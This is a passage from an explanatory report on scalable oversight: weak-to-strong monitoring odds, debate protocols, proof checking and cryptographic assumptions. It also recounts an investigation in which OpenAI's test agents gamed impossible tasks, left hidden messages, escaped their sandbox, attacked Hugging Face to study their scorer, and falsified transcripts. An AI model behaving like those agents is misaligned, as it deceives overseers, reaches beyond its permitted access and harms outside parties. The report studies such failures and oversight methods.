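A weak model might also oversee a much stronger one through models in between. The weak model checks one that is slightly stronger, and if that goes well, people trust the second model to check a third. The researchers call this nested scalable oversight. Each check is easier than having the weak model oversee the strongest one directly, but every check has to succeed, because one deceptive model in the chain could approve the next.

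Suppose both slopes are 1 and the overseer has an edge of *b* points over an evader of equal general ability. If *n* equal steps cover a general gap of Δ, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$p_n = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - b)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

For a gap of 400 points this gives the following.

| Overseer's edge (*b*) | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
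| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

Extra steps only add chances to fail unless the overseer has an advantage. When it does, a couple of steps help a little at this capability gap and can help much more at larger ones. In some of the researchers' calculations, splitting up the task raised the chance of success from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

They then put the measured slopes of the four games into the calculation, chose the best number of steps for each, and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

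| Game | Overseer's slope | Evader's slope | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Steeper than the evader's | Positive | 13.5% |
| Debate | Positive | About zero | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Steep | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Steeper than the evader's | Positive | 9.4% |

The capability gap is the same in every row, but the overseer does about five times as well in Debate as in Wargames. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that the rules of a contest can matter as much as the contestants' capability.

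Debate's 51.7 per cent is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The game's design keeps the judge from doing much worse than chance, but at this capability gap the judge gains almost nothing from the arguments.

Mafia has a similar floor that the estimate ignores. If the game begins with a night, five players remain at the first vote and three at the second. Villagers who ignored the discussion and held a fair lottery at each vote would then catch the Mafia player with a chance of 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3), or 47 per cent, however clever it was. The paper describes Debate as the only one of the four games in which random players often win, but that can't be right if the villagers in Mafia can agree on a lottery. Either a much cleverer opponent would talk the villagers into voting worse than chance, or the straight lines behind the 13.5 per cent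 are unreliable at such a large gap.

There is good reason to doubt the trend lines. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team's blog post about the study, lists models with general ratings from 1103, for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, to 1377, for a version of ChatGPT-4o. No two of these were 400 points apart, so the success rates depend on extending the trends beyond the data. So does the post's claim that success falls to almost zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points. (In the paper, Debate is an exception and levels off near 50 per cent.) The estimates also assume that no player reaches saturation and that the steps are independent. The researchers ran only single steps, and in practice a mistake at one step could make a mistake at the next more likely.

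Oversight also has to work repeatedly. An overseer that wins 90 per cent of its contests has less than an even chance of winning seven in a row. This hardly matters for a tax authority, which can keep operating after losing thousands of cases a year. Engels and colleagues, however, consider a superhuman AI that might escape human control permanently the first time oversight failed. They contrast their results with the American standard for civilian aircraft, which requires a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours.

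### Tests with newer models

All the models in the study are now badly out of date, and nobody seems to have replayed the four games with current ones. Today's models might continue the same trends, or some might have plateaued. The researchers also told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and trained models might deceive better. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part in Wargames so often that the researchers left it out.

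Later work has concentrated on debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports an experiment in which strong models answered programming problems and abstract visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In one version, the judge saw only a defence of the answer, while in the other it also saw comments from a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers.

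| Stronger model | Judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Judge's gain from hearing a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

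The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B's judge also depended on the wording of the instructions, and was only 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

In the third and fourth rows, the two models' solo scores differ by almost the same amount, 8.5 and 8.7 points, yet the critic helped one judge a great deal and the other hardly at all. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were testimony. Where debate worked, it helped mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

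Rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference, so an overseer could stop after one good critique and save the remaining tokens.

The experiment covered only five pairings, and the researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis. A computer can check the answers to the problems they used, which isn't true of many questions in oversight. Neither side in the debates was trying to deceive the judge, since both argued for what they believed. The experiment therefore tests how well a stronger model's honest mistakes can be caught, which is probably easier than catching its lies.

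Other attempts have done worse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found no benefit from the simple oversight methods they tried. They caution that their results are little evidence about more elaborate methods, but recommend checking whether any method works better than deferring to the model being evaluated.

### From compute to ratings

Engels and colleagues measured capability but not compute. Their results therefore bear on the claim that the side with the better model wins, but not directly on whether the side with more chips wins. Connecting the two requires working out how many rating points a given amount of compute adds.

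Other researchers have taken steps of this kind. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a general score, such as an Elo rating, from a model's training compute or release date, and then predicts performance on particular tasks from that score. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) looks at agents that learn by trial and error, and fits their ratings with a straight line:

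$$\text{Elo} = d\,\log_{10} C + \text{constant}$$

This means that every tenfold increase in training compute *C* adds the same number of points, *d*.

With such a line, the Elo system turns into the contest model from the start of this report. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If the rating rises with the logarithm of compute, then strength rises as a power of compute. For a player with slope *m* in a particular game, the returns to compute are

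$$k = \frac{m\,d}{400}$$

The two sides' slopes differ in all four games, so their returns to compute differ too. In Debate, the evader's returns are close to zero. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) did vary compute on both sides, in a different contest. It found that attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute, but gained less against larger models.

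Nobody has measured *d* for the models and games that Engels and colleagues used, and the answer depends heavily on it. If ten times the compute added 100 general points, a 400-point gap would correspond to a 10,000-fold difference in compute. If it added 200 points, the difference would be a hundredfold. The exam results from Mertens and colleagues convert to about 137 points, which would make the difference roughly 830-fold, though exams are only a rough guide to contests.

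At that rate, an evader with 100 times the overseer's training compute would lead by about 274 general points. If the evader's slope is 1, an overseer with no advantage of its own wins 17 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation from the same exam results. It wins 31 per cent of the time if the slope is 0.5, and half the time if the slope is zero.

This conversion covers only training compute. An overseer could also run its model for longer, or ask it the same question many times, and the ratings don't show how much that would help. To find out, researchers would have to replay the games with different token budgets for the two sides.

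## Checking a proof that was costly to find

In Engels and colleagues' Debate game, more capable evaders did no better than less capable ones, but this was measured on one set of models, and a future model might break the pattern. For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that extra compute will never help an evader. These tasks are the strongest counterexample to the argument that more compute wins, because their answers take a lot of work to find but very little to check.

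### Freivalds' check

Most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Suppose a company multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and gives an overseer the result, *C*. Each of the 100 million entries in *C* takes about 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 additions, so the full calculation takes about 2 trillion operations. An overseer who repeated it would need as much compute as the company.

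In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check. The overseer tosses a coin 10,000 times, writes the results as a column of 0s and 1s, *r*, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If *C* is right, the two sides always agree. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about 200 million operations. The test needs three such multiplications, so it takes about 600 million operations.

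A tiny example shows what happens when *C* is wrong. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

where the last entry of *C* should be 50. Two coin tosses can give four different columns.

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
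| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

Each check catches a wrong answer at least half the time. If an entry in *C* is wrong, changing the coin toss for its column from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the gap between the two sides in that row by exactly the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both values of the toss. If the overseer runs 20 separate checks, the probability that a wrong answer passes all of them is at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, just under one in a million. The 20 checks take about 12 billion operations, or 0.6 per cent of the number the multiplication took.

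The saving grows with the size of the matrices. If they are 100 times wider, ordinary multiplication takes a million times as many operations, but the check takes only 10,000 times as many. Faster ways of multiplying narrow the gap but haven't closed it. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), an OpenAI model found a method this autumn in which the number of operations grows as *n*<sup>9/4</sup>, where *n* is the width of the matrix. For the check, the number grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>.

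The company's compute doesn't enter this calculation, so in the contest model the evader's returns to compute are zero. But the company has to hand over *C* before the overseer tosses the coins that determine *r*, because anyone who already knew *r* could choose a wrong *C* that passes. AI chips round their results, so in practice the overseer has to tolerate small differences, and an evader could hide small errors among them. The check also can't show that *A* and *B* were the right matrices to multiply.

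### Questioning a prover

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described a more general way to check claims, the interactive proof. A verifier with limited compute puts questions to a prover who has unlimited compute and may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has at most a tiny probability of convincing it of a false one.

Cryptographers call a proof that reveals nothing except that a claim is true a zero-knowledge proof. In the standard illustration, a colour-blind inspector holds up two balls, and a company says that one is red and the other green. The balls look identical to the inspector, who puts them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the company whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the company always knows. If they are the same, no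 amount of computing power helps it do better than guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is again about one in a million. The inspector can therefore check the claim without ever learning which ball is red.

By 1990 several researchers, ending with Adi Shamir, had worked out which yes-or-no questions a verifier can settle in a reasonable time by questioning a prover. They are exactly the questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.) The theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the first class of questions and PSPACE is the second. One question in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A computer can try every line of play while remembering only one at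 a time, but on a big board this could take longer than the age of the universe. A verifier with an ordinary computer could still check the answer by questioning a prover.

The trick is to turn the question into arithmetic. Suppose that *f* is a formula made of additions and multiplications, with 100 inputs, and that the prover claims to know the total of *f* over every way of setting the inputs to 0 or 1. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> ways, too many to add up. The verifier proceeds as follows:

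1. It asks for a short formula in one variable, showing how the total depends on the first input.
2. It puts 0 and then 1 into the short formula and checks that the two values add up to the claimed total.
3. It picks a random number for the first input and asks the prover to justify the value that the short formula gives there.
4. It does the same for each of the other inputs. Once every input has a number, the verifier calculates *f* once, for itself, and compares.

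A prover who starts with a false total has to give a false short formula. If no input in *f* is raised to a power above 3, the true and false formulas can agree at three points at most. The verifier has 10<sup>18</sup> numbers to pick from, so the chance of it hitting one of those points at least once in the 100 rounds is below one in a quadrillion.

An honest prover may need an enormous amount of compute to answer these questions, though researchers have since designed versions for more ordinary calculations that need much less. A bigger obstacle for oversight is that every step has to be written as algebra, and no formula captures whether an AI system's advice was fair to a customer.

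### Debate in theory

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed using an opposing AI, instead of algebra, to find mistakes. Suppose two AI debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 2 trillion steps. One debater states what the computer's memory held halfway through. If the other disputes this, the mistake lies in the first half; otherwise, it lies in the second. Repeating this 41 times narrows the disagreement to a single step, which a human judge can check. That step can be a matter of human judgement, such as whether a sentence fairly summarises a paragraph.

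In an idealised version of debate, a judge with little compute can answer every question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly, both try to win, and the judge is right about the last step. Irving and colleagues ran only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and they warned that the training could be unsafe even if the finished debaters would be honest.

Their theory also allowed the debaters unlimited compute, and an honest debater might have needed it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more steps. The number of steps the honest side needs grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, this could mean a million steps against 10<sup>30</sup>. The judge makes a fixed number of judgements, however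 long the reasoning. The result contradicts the idea that more compute wins, but it applies only where an honest debater can lay out its reasoning in steps that people could check.

A dishonest debater can exploit that condition by presenting its own steps, with one mistake that nobody can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Beth Barnes gave an example in 2020 that involves prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. This claim is false for exactly one range. The honest debater can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors. But to identify the range for which the claim is false, it would have to find a factor,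 which no publicly known method can do in practice. If it picks a range at random, it has one chance in 1,000 of being right. The dishonest debater can make the argument without knowing which range contains the factor either.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this version, the opponent estimates the probability that each statement is true instead of having to find the mistake, and the first debater has to point to an estimate that is wrong. Suppose the opponent gives each of the 1,000 statements a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. If the statements are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 37 per cent, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. A debater who can't tell the false statement from the others can't show that any one estimate is wrong.

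This protection works only for arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the steps change slightly, which excludes a long chain of steps that must all hold. The honest debater also needs roughly as much compute as its opponent. An AI company can easily arrange this by using two copies of the same model. A regulator would have to match the company's compute to supply its own honest debater, and if it accepted one from the company instead, the company might have trained that debater to lose. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to remove the need for a second debater by extending interactive proofs with a single prover to calculations that consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement.

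All of this describes ideal players, but the real judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments benefited from hearing a critic in only three of five pairings.

### Proofs that nobody has read

A mathematical proof may take decades to find, but checking it takes little work by comparison. A reader can go through the written proof line by line, without coin tosses or an opponent. Human readers are slow and make mistakes, but a computer can do the checking if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean.

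Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is the part of the program that tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The test is the same whether the proof came from a person or a data centre, and whether or not the source was honest. Anyone can also export a proof and recheck it on a different machine, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

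AI companies put this to use in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. That is surprisingly little, though it excludes the compute used to train the model.

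One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation would do. An example is colouring the towns on a map where each road has a rule: whatever colour the town at one end has, exactly one colour is allowed at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, finding it is easy, because the colour of one town fixes those of all the towns connected to it. The difficulty comes when the best colouring breaks a few rules. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, distinguishing maps where some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from maps where no colouring obeys even 1 per cent is as hard as a large family of notoriously difficult problems.

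The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". A day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently nobody had yet understood the proof. But the paper comes with a Lean certificate, so mathematicians could rely on the theorem before any of them understood why it was true. An overseer who can rely on a result in this way, before understanding it, has little reason to fear a cleverer opponent.

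The papers without Lean code lack this protection. The authors have retracted three because of a sign error, and OpenAI warns in its notes that some unformalised results "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science papers.

Checking a proof with Lean usually takes little computing power. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that one new kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, in about 100 seconds. But longer proofs take more computation to check, and AI can write very long ones. Xena describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The writer's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. A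 mathematician can accept such a loan, but a regulator should rent its own machine, because whoever controls the machine can change the result it displays. At least one proof now runs to more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says that the present way of rechecking proofs with independent kernels won't work at such sizes.

A prover can also use compute to attack the checker. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that in July, Lean accepted a false proof because of a bug in its kernel, which the developers fixed within an hour of the report. AI models are now good at finding such bugs, so this part of the contest resembles ordinary software security. Defenders are in a strong position because a kernel is small and public. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and a user can require all of them to accept a proof. Claude wrote one of these kernels under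 close human supervision, along with a proof that its method of checking is consistent.

### What the theorem means

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't tell whether the statement means what people think it means.

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the formal statement is false. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, and trying to prove it would expose the mistake.

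A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. The misleading version replaces the requirement that two primes add up to the even number with a subtraction of this kind, which lets 3 and 3 pass as the answer for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

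A paper's code may not match its main theorem even when the prover is honest. Xena found that of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have been misled.

A person who knows Lean can usually compare a statement with the claim in a few minutes, but some statements depend on very long definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Expert attention is the scarce resource here, and a prover can use it up simply by writing long definitions.

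A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof is sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its Lean proof, and found that the two arguments don't correspond. If the formal statement matches the written theorem, the theorem still holds, but a reader can't cite the Lean proof in support of the written argument. They also show that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and legal prose is surely no easier.

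### From theorems to regulations

An overseer can check compliance with this little computation only if the rule is precise enough to state formally, the regulated party is required to supply the proof, and the facts used in the proof are trustworthy. Without that requirement, the overseer would have to find the proof itself, which takes most of the computation.

| What someone would have to prove | How precise is the rule? | What could be wrong with the inputs? |
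|---|---|---|
| A program never reads memory it shouldn't | Very | The company may be running different code |
| The tax due on these accounts is $2 million | Fairly | The accounts may omit cash or include fake invoices |
| A training run used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Fairly | The records may leave out some of the chips |
| A trader meant to honour an order | Not at all | Order records don't reveal intent |
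| An AI model is safe to release | Not at all | The model may have behaved better under test |

Proof checking is best suited to software, because a proof about a program can rule out a whole class of flaws. In tax, a valid proof can be useless, because a builder who keeps cash takings out of the accounts could still prove that every sum in them is correct. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company show that it had calculated something properly without opening its files, which would remove one common objection to inspection, but they would not show that the files were accurate.

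Most legal standards are too vague to state formally. Laws require prices to be fair, care to be reasonable and products to be safe, and courts decide what these words mean case by case. Regulators could write more precise rules, but planners would then know exactly what they have to get around. The model that kept rewording old tricks in Liu and colleagues' simulations could have attached a valid proof of compliance every time. A general anti-avoidance rule blocks such schemes, but it depends on a scheme's purpose, which nobody knows how to state in Lean.

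So checks that need little computing power will probably work for only parts of regulation, mostly calculations and software. That may still be useful, because a tax inspector who no longer had to check arithmetic could spend the time looking for missing cash.

### When hardness is only an assumption

Cryptography appears to give defenders an even larger advantage than proof checking does. Encrypting a message takes a fraction of a second. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and an attacker testing a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to test them all. If the attacker acquired a thousand times as much compute, the defender could cancel the gain by making the key ten bits longer.

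But those figures assume that the attacker has to try every key. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists for the cryptography in everyday use. Freivalds' check rests on a theorem, whereas people trust these systems because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. AI weakens that evidence because it can search for shortcuts the experts missed.

The first signs came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and improved the known attacks on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run it in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and see that it worked, according to *some notes about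 anthropics new results* (2026), from a blog on cryptographic engineering. The AES result only sped up an attack that remains impractical, so checking it required formal proofs and experts to read the statements being proved.

A more serious case came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The defenders' advantage had therefore always been smaller than everyone thought, and comparing the two sides' computing power could not have revealed this.

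Repairing a weakness in the mathematics takes longer than patching a program, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to another. Both companies had planned to spend several years switching and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Switching won't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored. The replacements are a set of American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and they rely on different mathematical problems without these weaknesses. Nobody has proved that those problems are hard either, and HAWK was also designed to resist quantum computers.

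The same doubt applies to some tools a regulator might use. The shortest proofs about large calculations, including many zero-knowledge proofs, are secure only if certain cryptographic problems are hard. Someone who secretly found a fast way to solve those problems could forge proofs of compliance that would still pass the regulator's checks.

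## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

A proof checker needs only the proof and a precise statement of what it proves. Someone investigating what many AI agents did last month, and why, has no such statement to check and has to read whatever records the agents' owner kept.

Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. They had far less computing power than OpenAI, but the company lent them some of its own and raised the limit when they asked. The case is therefore a rough test of how much an overseer gains when it is no longer short of computing power.

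### What happened in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave them tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym in tens of thousands of separate runs, each counted as one agent. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

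OpenAI was the first overseer to fail. It controlled the computing power its agents ran on and kept records of their actions and reasoning, but it learned of the break-in about a week late. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

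*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes an earlier sign, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. Staff later caught agents reaching the internet and cleaned up after them, but missed another escape two days later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had plenty of compute but wasn't using enough of it to watch its agents, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain any of this.

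### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who had warned in June that people might one day have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them as a contractor. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

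The investigators had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice. Their main evidence was a copy of the agents' message board and transcripts that each recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this evidence.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Tokens allowed per minute | Share of the agents' activity in the transcripts |
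|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million | About 30% (measured later) |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million | Just over 90% |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. When reassembled, the entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

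The investigators also worked out why the agents attacked. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check.

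Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

The message count is firmer than the findings about motives because it comes from the board itself. Those findings come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators did not have time to check those judgements in detail.

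### What $400,000 of tokens bought

Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone contained as much text as 10,000 novels, which would take 27 years to read at one novel a day. The investigators say that a similar inquiry without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

A higher token limit also made a difference. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million, reading all 1,300 once would take about 100 minutes at the first visit's limit and 10 minutes at the last visit's. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the whole set twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time. That would have taken about 20 hours at the first limit, which is most of the working time on a two-day visit, and about two hours at the last.

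The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of credits. OpenAI plans to spend about that much on compute every four minutes in 2026, and the American securities industry's database of orders costs about as much to run for a day. A government could easily afford this, but a nonprofit might struggle to pay for several investigations a year.

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free compute credits. OpenAI provided them generously, but a company that supplies its investigators' compute can also decide how thorough they can be. The researchers warned that relying on the credits could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

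Public money could end the dependence on free credits, but it might not have bought access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual filters. Those filters block hacking material, which got in the way of reading about a hack. OpenAI switched them off for the investigators, who call this crucial to their work.

### More analysis than anyone could read

In six days, the investigators' AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to follow, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings. In three of the twelve searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of what the last round produced. Buying twice as many tokens would only have added to the unread pages. India's search for ghost firms had the same problem.

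Time was especially short because the transcripts stayed at OpenAI. The investigators couldn't check doubtful passages while writing up their findings elsewhere, so they mark several anecdotes as unconfirmed. They also received the full copy of the message board only near the end of the last day of their first visit.

The hurry was partly the investigators' own choice. On 3 August they proposed that OpenAI give them a much broader set of data, but said they would go ahead without it as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI replied that assembling all the data would take substantially longer and chose the faster option. The investigators published about six weeks after the attack, whereas regulators took nearly five months to explain the flash crash.

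### Finding out what was missing

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On their first two visits, they worked with transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion, and at first they didn't know how much the selection left out.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

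In response, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board during the incident and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts. When the investigators repeated their test, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set. If 5 per cent of the messages had come from agents whose transcripts were missing, the investigators would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of linking at least 99.

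Like Freivalds' check on a multiplication, this test needs little compute and uses a small random sample to expose a fault in something too big to check in full. Its weakness is that OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts. The test would not reveal conversations held elsewhere, and the investigators know of a few.

The token limit more than doubled between the second and third visits, but the number of transcripts more than quadrupled, and Wijk and colleagues attribute most of what they learned next to the additional transcripts. For example, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others. They had previously thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. More computing power applied to the first 285 transcripts could not have recovered what the missing ones contained.

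### Records that the agents had falsified

On the third visit, the investigators discovered that some transcripts were false. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain such entries. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST".

All the fakes the investigators found were small and about as obvious as this one. The agents were testing a way to deceive the scorer and seem to have given little thought to human readers. An earlier search of the transcripts for signs of deception had still missed the fakes. The investigators came across some while following up its results, then wrote a search specifically for tampering, which found the rest of the 96. The improvement came from asking a better question, as in Sadowski and Chudziak's tax tests.

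A well-made fake would look like any other entry. The investigators doubt that there were many, because they would expect agents that could make them to have also left some half-successful attempts, and they saw none. That is reasonable, but it relies on what they didn't find. They are also unsure about the message board, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy.

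More compute helps detect false records only if there is something to compare them with. Here the investigators could check the transcripts against the board. In the stock market, the broker and the exchange report the same order separately, so neither can easily falsify the account alone. Companies could protect themselves by storing agents' records where the agents can't reach them, but they have to do it before anything goes wrong.

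Investigators can sometimes use computation to reconstruct missing information from the traces it left. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, and OpenAI said it could not recover the times within its limits on time and compute. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested the method on times they knew, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

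### An analyst that had taken part

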